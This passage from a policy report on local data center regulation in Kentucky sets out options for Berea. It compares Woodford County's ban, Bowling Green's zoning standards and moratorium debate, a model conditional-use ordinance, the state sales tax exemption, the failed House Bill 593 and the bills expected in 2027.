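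Berea could also follow Lexington and deal with old zoning language separately. If its ordinance lists a use that a developer might rely on, such as "data processing," the council could remove it with a short text amendment while the detailed rules are still in progress. Judging by the manufactured-homes amendment, a simple change could take about eight weeks. Removing the use would protect the city after the moratorium only if Berea, like Lexington, prohibits uses that its ordinance does not list.

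If the rules are still unfinished in the fall of 2027, the council will have to decide on an extension before November 17. An ordinance that needs two readings at regular meetings would need its first reading by November 2, which is a statewide election day. Starting in October would be safer and would give residents time to ask what the city did during the first year.

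## Woodford County and Bowling Green: permanent rules

Berea's council could follow its moratorium with a ban, or with zoning rules that allow data centers under set conditions. Woodford County, just west of Lexington, banned them in September 2026. Bowling Green, Kentucky's third-largest city, rejected a moratorium in June and adopted zoning rules instead. Neither had a specific project to decide on.

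### Woodford County's ban

On September 8 the Woodford County Fiscal Court voted unanimously to prohibit construction of data centers, landfills and large battery storage systems. Niemeyer (2026) reported in *A Kentucky county becomes first in state to permanently ban data center construction* that the Kentucky Association of Counties knew of no earlier permanent ban by a county in the state. A National League of Cities tracker showed only a dozen local governments nationwide enacting such bans in 2026.

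News reports name the three banned uses but do not give the ordinance's definitions. The definition of a data center matters most, because a narrow one could allow small sites and a broad one could raise the same problem as Georgetown's proposed ban.

Judge-Executive James Kay's main reason for the ban was to protect farmland. Woodford is Kentucky's 14th-smallest county by area and has some of the state's most valuable Thoroughbred horse farms. Kay called the county's land "finite" and "irreplaceable", and said the ban was part of a years-long effort against sprawl.

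County officials had other reasons. In June, Kay said the local grid could not support most proposed data centers, according to LEX 18. The county had also bought the former Yokohama plant in Versailles, partly to keep it from becoming a data center, and wanted to use the site for jobs that would add to the local tax base.

There was particular concern in Midway, one of the county's two cities. Mayor Grayson Vandegrift told WEKU (2026) that Kentucky Utilities had identified the city as having high-voltage power because large transmission towers stand in its industrial park. He did not know of any data center company looking there.

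Kay said the court chose a ban over a moratorium because residents were universally opposed to data centers. "We don't want them," he told Niemeyer. A ban also spared the county a fight like the one in Burgin. Kay didn't want to write regulations and then hope developers wouldn't find loopholes.

Woodford County's fiscal court worked with the Versailles and Midway city councils on a countywide ban, according to LEX 18. If each council passes its own ban, the county will avoid a dispute like the one that has reached court in Simpson County. The fiscal court there applied its data center ordinance inside the city of Franklin, and the developer says a county cannot do that.

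A later fiscal court could repeal the ban, and Kay said the community might reconsider if data centers became cleaner and less intrusive.

### Whether a local government can ban a business

Daviess County's judge-executive, Charlie Castlen, believes that a county can set rules for data centers but cannot ban them outright, though he cited no statute or court decision when he spoke to the Kentucky Lantern. Simpson County's judge-executive, Mason Barnes, was careful to say that his county's ordinance was not an outright ban, according to WNKY's *Simpson County moves to regulate data centers amid development debate*. Kay answered that residents don't want data centers and that farmland needs protection. Those are reasons for his county's ban, but they don't explain where the county got the power to pass it.

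Zoning is the most likely source of that power. It routinely excludes businesses from particular places, and in Lexington a business that appears on no zone's list of uses cannot open anywhere in the county. A ban on data centers does the same explicitly. If Woodford County adopted its ban as a zoning text amendment, with a planning commission hearing and recommendation, a developer would have few grounds to challenge the procedure. In June the county asked its attorney to draft a prohibition and its planning commission to review the zoning rules, but it is unclear whether the county adopted the final ordinance as a zoning amendment.

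The other possible source is KRS 67.083, which lists the general powers of fiscal courts. Calloway County Fiscal Court's *Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a draft ordinance for a county with no countywide data center regulation, relies on that section and on the need to protect public health, safety and welfare. But the section also requires counties to follow Chapter 100 for planning and zoning. A developer could argue that a land-use ban is a form of zoning, so the county had to follow the zoning procedure.

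Even with the right procedure, a ban could fail because of what it prohibits. Pennsylvania courts require each municipality to allow every lawful use of land somewhere within its borders, and a countywide ban would be hard to defend under that rule. A Kentucky court would have to decide whether state law has a similar rule. Kentucky's dry counties show that a local ban on a lawful trade is possible, but state law expressly authorizes votes on alcohol sales, and the legislature has passed no such law for data centers.

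A developer could also rely on Section 2 of the Kentucky Constitution, which prohibits arbitrary power and which courts use to review zoning decisions. Farmland preservation is a strong answer to that challenge for a horse farm, but a weaker one for Midway's industrial park or the Yokohama plant, where a data center would replace no pasture. For those sites the county would need evidence about the grid, noise or water, since opposition from residents would not be enough by itself.

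The tax incentives that the legislature created in 2025 to attract data centers seem to give a developer only another weak argument against the ban. They do not oblige any county to accept a project, and Governor Beshear has said that each local government decides for itself. A federal claim for compensation would also be difficult, since a landowner under the ban can still farm the land or sell it for another use.

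Castlen's statement is therefore too broad, but the ban is untested. Searches found no lawsuit against it, which is weak evidence that it is legal because no developer had proposed a project in Woodford County, so none had an obvious reason to sue.

### Bowling Green's two votes

Bowling Green's commissioners voted on a moratorium and on permanent rules at the same two meetings. Commissioner Dana Beasley-Brown proposed a six-month "due diligence period" that would have paused applications, zoning amendments, permits and business registrations for data centers. The commission rejected it 3-2 on June 2, according to WNKY's *Bowling Green rejects data center pause, advances regulations after lengthy debate* (2026). Carlos Bailey voted with Beasley-Brown, while Mayor Todd Alcott and commissioners Melinda Hill and Sue Parrigin voted no. The permanent zoning rules passed their first reading 5-0.

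On June 16, after more than four hours of public comment, the commission adopted the rules, again by 5-0. Beasley-Brown then brought back the moratorium. WNKY's *Bowling Green approves data center regulations, rejects six-month review period* (2026) reported that members voted 4-1 to put it on the agenda but rejected it by the same 3-2 split. The crowd chanted "vote them out".

The city could adopt both measures, and Beasley-Brown and Bailey voted for both. The planning commission for Warren County and its cities had recommended the rules on March 19. Even without the city commission's approval that night, they would have taken effect on June 17 unless the city voted them down, according to WNKY's *What You Need to Know* (2026). If the same deadline applies in Berea, its council will have about 90 days to act on any rules its planning commission recommends.

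Hill opposed the moratorium, saying the city would be telling businesses, "Sorry, we're closed for business." Parrigin, another opponent, pointed to the Kentucky Transpark, an industrial park that was controversial when the city proposed it and now supports more than 3,800 jobs. The local NAACP branch replied that a brief pause would not mean the city was closed, only that its leaders wanted an open process.

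Beasley-Brown said that a single data center could use up the electric capacity that later employers would need, and that those employers might bring hundreds of permanent jobs.

The second objection was legal risk. Parrigin called a moratorium "reckless", and Warren County's judge-executive, Doug Gorman, said he did not want to "go to court and lose". WKU Herald's *Warren County takes action against data centers* reported that Gorman was referring to the lawsuit against Cave City. But Cave City's developer had an application on file and Bowling Green had none, so Bowling Green's risk would have been lower.

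Parrigin and Gorman also said that a moratorium would not stop an owner from selling an existing factory to a data center company. Gorman claimed in a presentation that the buyer could convert it with "zero restrictions", according to WKU Public Radio's *Bowling Green city leaders give final approval to zoning restrictions* (2026). The sale would be hard to stop, but the conversion would normally need permits, and Beasley-Brown's proposal would have paused those. Lexington's moratorium stopped a similar project in an existing building this way. Gorman's warning makes more sense for a place that adopts a moratorium and never writes rules, because the old zoning applies again when the pause ends.

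Residents complained that officials had done the work out of sight. Parrigin partly agreed, saying that professional staff had done the due diligence "behind the scenes". Barry Brown, a candidate for magistrate, said officials had discussed the rules for eight months while the public heard of them only in June. The Warren County City-County Planning Commission had in fact held a public hearing on March 19, but its *Summary of Changes* (2026) listed data centers among dozens of other amendments, on subjects such as vape shops and air taxis. The city scheduled its own information session for June 23, a week after the final vote, according to its *Strong Standards Proactive Approach to Data Center Zoning* (2026).

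Supporters of the rules disagreed about their purpose. Hill wanted the city to stay open to business. Eric Aldridge, a county magistrate, told residents that he didn't want data centers either and that strict zoning was the way to keep them out. He called a moratorium "just kicking the can down the road" in WNKY's *Warren County Moves Ahead on Data Center Regulations, No Projects in Talks*.

The fiscal court later passed the same rules unanimously, according to the WKU Herald's *Fiscal court gives final approval to data center regulations*. A developer therefore can't avoid them by moving a project across the city line, an option Panattoni had in Mercer County.

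### What Bowling Green's rules prevent

**Distance.** A data center must stand at least 500 feet from its property lines and 1,500 feet from homes, schools, churches, hospitals and nursing homes. Exhaust stacks and other emission points must be 2,000 feet from residential property. Sound from a single source drops by about 9.5 decibels between 500 and 1,500 feet over open ground, so it would sound roughly half as loud to most people.

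The buffers also rule out small lots. A square, one-story building of 250,000 square feet would need a parcel of about 52 acres to meet the 500-foot rule on every side. It would also need about 240 acres without homes, including its own site. Hill said that only the Transpark could feasibly host a data center.

The 1,500-foot buffer may not protect farms and shops. WNKY's *What Warren County's City-County Planning Commission data center regulations require* includes agricultural and commercial uses in the buffer, but the planning commission's summary shows that a late amendment removed agricultural and commercial districts. KLC also leaves them off its list of protected uses.

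**Noise.** WKU Public Radio's *Bowling Green leaders consider data center regulations, reject moratorium* (2026) reported limits on noise, but WKU Herald's *Bowling Green commissioners approve restrictions on data centers* (2026) reported that no rule directly addressed it. Developers may have to show how they will limit noise without having to meet a set decibel level, which would explain the difference. None of these accounts gives a decibel limit. Without one, a neighbor who complains about a constant hum has no clear standard to cite, and the 1,500-foot buffer is the main protection against noise.

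Backup generators may run only in emergencies, power failures and tests. Routine tests must take place between noon and 5 p.m. on weekdays. Gas generators or batteries are preferred under the rules. These limits control where and when exhaust is released more than how much, so a long power failure would still mean many hours of generator exhaust.

The heat rule is much stricter. According to KLC, waste heat cannot raise the air temperature four feet above the ground beyond natural conditions. The rule could be almost impossible to meet if the city measures next to the cooling equipment, but it might have little effect if the city measures at a distant property line.

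**Water.** All liquid-cooled equipment must use a closed loop, and the developer must submit a water conservation plan. The closed-loop rule prevents the simplest kind of wasteful cooling but may still allow an evaporative tower outside the building to cool the loop. The published summaries include no daily limit in gallons.

**Utility upgrades.** The developer must pay for any new infrastructure the site needs. It must also submit a letter from each utility confirming that service to other customers will not suffer. KLC says the letter covers the availability, reliability, quality and safety of service. That list does not include price, so the letter would not protect other customers from higher bills.

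The letter also depends on the judgment of a utility that would profit from the sale. In Berea, where the city owns the utility, the council could ask for an independent study before accepting such a letter.

Before construction, a professional engineer must prepare a plan for removing the facility and restoring the site when it closes, with an estimate of the cost. The developer must back the plan with a bond or letter of credit. The main question is whether the bond or letter of credit will still cover the work as costs rise over several decades.

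The zoning district matters as much as these standards, because data centers are a permitted use in heavy industrial zones and the city has little room to refuse one that complies. Meredith Wilson, interim head of the chamber of commerce, said she had told a caller from a Bitcoin-mining data center that it was "a hard no in our community". If the city's definition includes Bitcoin mines, her answer would not legally prevent a company from opening one if it bought suitable land and met the standards.

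### The November election in Bowling Green

All four commissioners were on the November ballot. Tom Morris, a businessman who had called the rules "necessary, but not sufficient", won a seat and ended Hill's 12 years on the commission. He also finished ahead of Parrigin. The mayor and Parrigin now face three members who support a moratorium.

The county's Democratic Party chair said in WKU Public Radio's *Data center concerns sparked major wins for local candidates* (2026) that Morris, Beasley-Brown and Bailey had pledged to pass one within 30 days of starting their new terms in January 2027. Morris said he would raise the issue but had not settled the details, and no vote was scheduled. The zoning rules stay in force unless the commission changes them.

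A moratorium passed now would be harder to explain than one passed in June. Most places that adopt a pause say they need time to write rules, but Bowling Green already has rules that Hill called the strictest in the country. Supporters of a moratorium would need to identify what those rules lack. Before the election, Beasley-Brown called them the "bare minimum" and named noise and environmental risks among the gaps, according to WKU Public Radio's *Data center concerns give grassroots organizing new focus in southcentral Kentucky*. A pause to write a decibel limit and study the area's sinkholes would have a clear purpose. It would also mean that city and county rules no longer matched, because developers could still apply to build data centers in the rest of Warren County unless the fiscal court adopted a pause too.

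### The Kentucky Resources Council's model

By early June, the Kentucky Resources Council had released a model ordinance that offers a middle course between banning data centers and making them a permitted use, according to WUKY's *As the data center debate comes to Kentucky* (2026). The ordinance creates a new zoning classification for data centers, so officials no longer have to fit them into an older category, and requires a conditional use permit for each project. The council's director, Ashley Wilmes, told Ramlagan that the permit is meant to maximize public input.

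The model covers noise from cooling systems and backup generators, contaminated cooling water released into the air, and water and energy use. It also addresses the effect on utility customers, which Bowling Green's rules largely leave to the utilities. Wilmes objects to rules based on floor area, such as Louisville's proposed limit of 500,000 square feet, because a small building can use a lot of power and make a lot of noise.

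A dispute in Franklin shows why the separate classification matters. In March 2026 the city's planning commission approved a preliminary plan for a four-unit data center with its own power generation. The plaintiffs in *Franklin Data Center Lawsuit* (2026) are appealing, arguing that the commission wrongly treated the project as a permitted use. If the ordinance had named data centers and required a permit for them, the commission would not have had to decide which category the project belonged in.

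In December 2025, Simpson County tried to require a conditional use permit for each data center. Its ordinance also limits data centers to heavy industrial zones. Barnes was most worried about on-site power generation, because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power supplier, had said it could not supply the site. The developer had said it would withdraw if it needed a permit, according to WKU Public Radio's *Simpson Co. passes ordinance placing greater restrictions on data centers* (2026). A company later sued instead. A permit requirement can therefore deter a developer almost as much as a ban, even before a hearing.

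The permit has a drawback for residents too. An appointed board of adjustment, not the elected council, decides whether to grant it, and the board must base its decision on evidence. Opponents can influence the conditions, but the board can't refuse a project that meets the ordinance's standards just because residents oppose it.

### How the options compare

The table compares a ban like Woodford County's, the permitted-use standards for Bowling Green's heavy industrial zones, and the council's model.

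| | Ban | Permitted use with standards | Conditional use permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | High, if the definition is clear | High for a developer that meets the standards, low for neighbors who oppose it | Low until the board decides |
| Legal risk | Untested in Kentucky | Lowest, unless the standards leave no usable site | Moderate, because either side can appeal each decision |
| Enforcement | Officials mainly need to identify data centers | Officials need measurable limits and people to check them | Officials review compliance, and the board can revoke a permit |
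| Possible revenue | None from new data centers | Available if a site qualifies | Available, though the process may deter developers |

Enforcement is a stronger reason to use conditional use permits than the debate in Bowling Green suggested. KRS 100.237 requires an official to review these permits at least once a year until the owner has permanently met every condition. A small city would still need expert help to check noise or water use at a large site. Mercer County's rejected ordinance would have made the developer pay for inspectors, and Berea could add a similar fee to any of its rules.

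The revenue lost to a ban depends on local tax rates and on whether a developer would have come without the ban. Bowling Green taxed real property at 20.3 cents per $100 in 2025, according to the City of Bowling Green's *Legal Publications*. At that rate, a data center with $1 billion in taxable real estate would pay the city about $2 million a year, less than 2 percent of its $110.2 million general fund budget. Equipment taxes could add to that, and schools could receive much more.

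Permanent jobs would probably be a smaller loss. Meta told WKU Public Radio that its hyperscale campus in Gallatin, Tennessee, supports about 65 operational jobs. A county that keeps an industrial site for a factory, as Woodford hopes to do with the Yokohama plant, could end up with more jobs than a data center would bring, but it could also wait years for a buyer.

In Berea, strict standards may have the same effect as a ban. City planners could check by drawing Bowling Green's 1,500-foot buffer around every home, school and church and seeing which industrial land remains. If no site of about 50 acres is left, the standards would amount to a ban, and a developer could challenge them as one. The council would then do better to pass an open ban with a record of its reasons, or to choose a shorter buffer with an enforceable noise limit. If one or two sites remain, a conditional use permit would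 let the city study each project's power supply and water use before deciding.

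## What the Kentucky legislature may change in 2027

Kentucky's legislature, the General Assembly, opens a 30-day session on January 5, 2027, seven weeks after Berea's vote. Lawmakers expect to consider a bill making data centers pay the full cost of their utility service, and they may reduce a state tax break. They could also override any rules Berea writes.

The session must end by March 30, and most new laws take effect 90 days after it ends. Berea should know by mid-April what the legislature has done, and would have to follow any new law from about late June.

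### The sales tax exemption

In 2024 the legislature exempted data center equipment from the state's sales tax and its use tax, which applies to goods bought elsewhere and used in Kentucky. At first only projects in Jefferson County could qualify, according to the Hoptown Chronicle's *Beshear calls for ending state tax incentives for data centers*. In 2025 House Bill 775 extended the exemption to all 120 counties. Governor Andy Beshear let that bill become law without signing it, WDRB reported.

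The minimum investment depends on the county's population, under the Kentucky General Assembly's *Definitions for KRS 154.20-220 to 154.20-229*.

| County population | Minimum investment within five years |
|---|---|
| 100,000 or more | $450 million |
| More than 50,000 but less than 100,000 | $100 million |
| 50,000 or less | $25 million |

Owners, operators and tenants can all qualify for the exemption. Those that invest at least $450 million can get it for up to 50 years, and those that invest less can get it for up to 25 years. A company that only prepares a site for others must invest $150 million and can get it for up to 15 years.

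Madison County had 92,701 residents at the 2020 census, so a data center in Berea would probably need to meet the $100 million minimum. Based on the Louisville campus, a 25 MW site would cost an estimated $680 million, enough to qualify for the full 50 years.

The exemption covers servers, software, cooling systems, backup generators and substations, along with repairs and replacements. It does not cover electricity, office equipment or building materials. If a company misses its investment target, the state cancels the agreement and bills the company for the unpaid tax with interest. Companies must also report each year what they bought and how much tax they avoided. Those reports are not confidential, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *Exemption for certain data center equipment*.

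Suppose a company buys $500 million of equipment and then spends $300 million on replacements every five years. At Kentucky's 6 percent rate, the tax forgone would be:

- $30 million on the first purchase
- $18 million on each round of replacements, or $162 million for nine rounds
- $192 million in total over 50 years, before inflation

Most of the tax savings are on replacement equipment. The law firm FBT Gibbons argues in *Kentucky's Data Center Tax Incentive* that a data center's first equipment might be exempt even without the 2024 and 2025 laws, under Kentucky's rules for manufacturers and processors. If so, those laws would account for only the $162 million saved on replacements.

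The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, estimated that the state could lose more than $2 billion in sales tax if developers built four of the proposed data centers. At the 6 percent sales tax rate, that loss would correspond to about $33 billion in equipment, or just over $8 billion per site. This is plausible for hyperscale campuses over several decades, since the Louisville campus has a projected lifetime investment of $11 billion.

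The estimated amount is a loss only if the companies would have come without the exemption. Beshear thinks they would have, because they "can afford the construction". House Speaker David Osborne has objected to judging the incentive without considering the wider economy, according to News From The States.

The Kentucky Energy Planning and Inventory Commission recommends regularly monitoring the cost of Kentucky's exemption. According to the commission, the cost of a Texas property tax incentive with no annual cap grew from about $130 million in 2021 to more than $1 billion a year by 2023. Texas replaced the incentive with a capped program.

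### What House Bill 593 would have required

Representative Josh Bray, a Republican from Mount Vernon in neighboring Rockcastle County, introduced House Bill 593 in February 2026. The bill covered data centers with a peak demand of at least 15 MW and an average load of at least 60 percent of that peak, as well as any project approved for the tax exemption, whatever its size.

The Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to data centers* (2026), the version that the House passed, set out how a data center would get electricity:

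1. **Application.** The company would describe its site and power needs and pay a nonrefundable fee of at least $75,000. If the utility's studies cost more than that, the company would pay the difference.
2. **Studies.** The utility would work out how to serve the data center without harming other customers' service or rates.
3. **Contract.** The company would pay in advance for the estimated cost of new infrastructure and take on all other costs of serving it. Above a certain size, it would also need a dedicated source of power.

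The fee was meant to discourage speculative requests. The advance payment mattered more because it would have protected other customers if a utility built a substation for a project that never opened.

In December 2025, Bray said the bill would include location requirements for data centers to get "local buy in", WKMS (2025) reported. The House version had none. Instead, it required a company seeking the tax exemption to certify that its project "complies or will comply with all applicable local requirements".

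Under that clause, a company that ignored Berea's rules could have lost its tax savings. But the clause gave cities no new powers, and it would have done little in a place like Burgin, which had no zoning rules. It also would not have affected companies that did not want the exemption, and Beshear said in August that some companies seemed to be moving away from applying for it.

### Whether the bill would have covered Berea's utility

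House Bill 593 would have applied to Berea Municipal Utilities (BMU), because the bill's first two sections covered city-owned utilities. The table compares city-owned utilities' obligations with those of the utilities that the Public Service Commission (PSC) regulates.

| Subject | City-owned utilities | PSC-regulated utilities |
|---|---|---|
| State approval of each contract | Not required | Required from the PSC |
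| Deadline for data center rates and terms | 180 days after the law took effect | 90 days after the PSC issued its regulations |
| Size above which dedicated power was required | 25 MW | 250 MW |
| Advance payment for a wholesale supplier's new infrastructure | Not mentioned | Required where a cooperative supplies the power |
| Extra terms to protect other customers from risk | Left to the city | The PSC could require them |

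The 25 MW limit would have been useful in Berea because the city would have needed to identify a power source for any larger data center before signing a contract.

The bill was weaker on wholesale power, which BMU buys from KYMEA. A supply contract counted as dedicated power only if the city's utility had signed it, so one signed by KYMEA might not have qualified. The data center would have had to pay in advance for BMU's new infrastructure, but the bill did not clearly require the same for KYMEA's. A broader clause made the data center responsible for all costs of serving it, which could have included KYMEA's charges.

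Lawmakers could fix this by naming agencies such as KYMEA in the next bill, just as the 2026 bill named the cooperatives' wholesale suppliers. They could also require a minimum bill and an exit fee, which the 2026 bill's sections on city-owned utilities left out.

The second section would have barred city utilities from charging other customers for new water, sewer or gas infrastructure that served a data center. In Berea, households would not have had to pay for a larger treatment plant if a data center needed one.

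If the legislature passes the same bill in 2027 and it takes effect in late June, BMU would have until about late December to publish its data center rates, a month after Berea's moratorium is due to end. The bill's contract rules would apply to any data center contract BMU signs after the bill takes effect, even before it publishes its rates, but not to contracts signed earlier.

### Why the bill failed in the Senate

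The House passed the bill 90-8 on March 4. A Senate committee received it on March 27. The bill got two of its three required readings that month, but the full Senate never voted on it, according to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 593* (2026).

Supporters then added its language to another measure, Senate Bill 197. The House budget committee removed the language on April 15, the last day of the session. When asked what had blocked the bill, Bray blamed "just the Senate in general", according to WKYU's *Kentucky data center regulations stripped from bill as legislative session closes* (2026).

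Louisville Gas and Electric and Kentucky Utilities (LG&E/KU) had opposed the bill. Bray said the company considered it a "one-size-fits-all approach" and did not want limits on how it set rates for very large customers. The company had already asked the PSC to approve its own terms, under which a large data center would sign a 15-year contract and pay for at least 80 percent of the energy it expected to use. Bray said the electric cooperatives, Google, Meta and Amazon supported his bill.

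Senate President Robert Stivers, a Republican from Manchester, took a position close to LG&E/KU's. He suggested that investor-owned utilities should be able to write their own terms with the PSC's approval. The state energy commission also says that one approach will not suit every utility.

The objection has some merit, but House Bill 593 set only minimum requirements, and each utility would still have written its own rates and terms. LG&E/KU's argument also depends on the PSC checking those terms, which does not help Berea's residents because the PSC does not set BMU's rates. Without a state minimum, the terms for a city-owned utility would be whatever the council negotiates.

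Stivers agrees that developers should pay for the lines, substations and power plants they need, and wrote in *Kentucky Can Lead on Data Centers Without Leaving Communities Behind* that existing customers should never bear those costs. The House and Senate leaders therefore disagree more about whether to put the details into law than about who should pay.

### The governor's executive order

Beshear's August 6 order is meant to fill the gap left by the bill. Besides requiring energy plans, it directs the PSC to reject rate increases that would charge other customers for data center costs, Niemeyer (2026) reported in *Beshear issues executive order to protect against 'harmful impacts' of data centers*. It also tells the state's environmental agency to deny permits to data centers that would harm air quality, water quality or water supply.

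Critics have questioned whether a governor can give the PSC such instructions. Beshear calls the order "fully enforceable", according to WKYT's *Beshear defends executive order on data centers* (2026). Even if it is, its instructions to the PSC do not protect BMU's customers. The environmental part of the order could affect a project in Berea, because a data center there would still need state permits for some equipment, such as large generators.

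Beshear cannot run for a third consecutive term, and the next governor will take office in December 2027, less than a month after Berea's moratorium is due to end. That governor could revoke the order but could not repeal a law, which only the legislature can do.

### The November 2026 elections

Candidates who opposed data centers or wanted more openness about them won local elections in Cave City, Burgin and Bowling Green, and WVXU reported similar results near proposed sites in Simpson and Mason counties.

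The issue also affected at least one legislative race. Representative Kim King, whose district includes Mercer County, voted for the 2025 tax exemption but also cosponsored House Bill 593. Her campaign ran an ad presenting her as tough on data centers. She won by 17 percentage points, down from nearly 50 against the same opponent in 2024.

McCracken County, in western Kentucky, was an exception. Judge-Executive Craig Clymer welcomed a large data center there and won reelection with more than 12,000 votes to about 7,600 for his challenger, Paducah Mayor George Bray, according to Holzman in *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers*. But Bray also supported the project and only wanted more benefits for his city, so opponents of the data center had no clear way to vote against it.

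These results are stronger evidence of opinion near disputed projects than across the state. Democrats also did well generally in November, which may explain part of King's smaller margin. The results may still pressure the Senate, where the last bill failed.

### Bills expected in 2027

Bray has said he will file "a more robust version" of House Bill 593 in the first week of the session. He called data centers the most complicated issue he has worked on as a legislator, according to WUKY's *Kentucky lawmakers expect to take another shot at a data center bill*. Searches found no published text of his new bill, so it is unclear whether the bill will include the location requirements he dropped in 2026.

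Representative Adam Moore, a Lexington Democrat, is preparing a bill on the effects of hyperscale data centers and the secrecy around proposals for them, according to Niemeyer's *Democratic state lawmaker prepares data center regulation bill for next year*. Moore's 2026 bill to protect utility customers never got out of committee. He said in October that new legislation could largely copy Beshear's order, according to WVXU's *'Kentuckians are watching'* (2026).

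The tax exemption has lost support in both parties. Beshear and Republican state Representative Timmy Truett want to end it, as does US Representative James Comer, a Republican running for governor in 2027. Senator Robby Mills, who chairs the Senate Republican caucus, has suggested cutting its term to 10 years. He argued that developers now care more about getting power quickly, but later said discussions were continuing.

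In the $500 million example, a 10-year term would cover the first purchase and one round of replacements. The tax forgone would fall from $192 million to $48 million.

*Kentucky's data center tax incentives might get a second look* (James, 2026) reports that Stivers, who championed the exemption, may accept changes but does not expect a repeal. A repeal in 2027 could also need a three-fifths vote in each chamber, because Kentucky's constitution requires that margin for bills that raise revenue in odd-year sessions. Companies that already have agreements with the state would probably argue that a repeal could not cancel those agreements.

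A smaller exemption might lead fewer developers to look for sites in Kentucky. The drop could be limited if other states also cut back. Ohio, Arizona, Nebraska and Illinois have paused similar incentives.

Industry groups emphasize local revenue. The *Kentucky Statewide Data Center Report* (2026), from the technology trade association NetChoice, estimates that a $4 billion data center in central Kentucky would produce $331 million in local taxes over 12 years (about $28 million a year), including $206 million for schools.

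At the Louisville campus's cost per megawatt, however, $4 billion would pay for about 145 MW, more than ten times Berea's average load. The city, the county and other taxing districts would also have to share the $125 million that does not go to schools.

Local governments want help but don't want to lose their authority. KLC has defended cities' freedom to pause new land uses, and some lawmakers say communities should keep full control. Diane Floyd, an opponent of the Mercer County project, told lawmakers in October that full local control is too much to ask of local officials because they lack the expertise to negotiate "on equal footing with the wealthiest companies on earth".

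Environmental and consumer groups want stronger protections for customers than LG&E/KU's own terms provide, WKYU reported.

### How a state law could affect Berea's rules

Kentucky cities get their zoning power from the legislature, which can also limit it. The legislature could therefore prohibit local moratoriums and bans, or require cities to allow data centers in certain districts. It recently limited local zoning of manufactured homes in House Bill 160.

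No plan that Bray, Moore or Stivers has described publicly would take zoning decisions away from cities. But the legislation expected in 2027 could include requirements for how developers get hyperscale projects approved, according to DBL Law's *Kentucky Lawmakers Eye New Data Center Regulations*. Depending on their wording, those requirements could add to Berea's process or replace part of it.

Bowling Green's rules are one possible model. Commissioner Melinda Hill said in October that Beshear had contacted local leaders because he wanted to use the rules "for the entire state", WKU Public Radio reported. Hill was defending her vote for the rules during a reelection campaign, and it is unclear from her account whether Beshear wanted a law or only an example for other communities.

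If the legislature made those rules a statewide minimum, Berea would get a 1,500-foot buffer from homes and could still adopt stricter limits. If it made them a uniform standard, a data center that complied might be allowed in Berea's heavy industrial districts without a conditional use permit. A uniform standard could also override Woodford County's ban and Lexington's proposed 25 MW cap.

Kentucky could set standards for data centers without overriding local ones, as it does with setbacks for merchant power plants, which sell electricity on the wholesale market. A state board approves or rejects these plants, but a setback adopted by a local planning commission takes precedence over the state's. A data center law could similarly state that stricter local rules remain in force. Berea's officials can check for that provision when Bray files his bill in January and still have time to request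 it.
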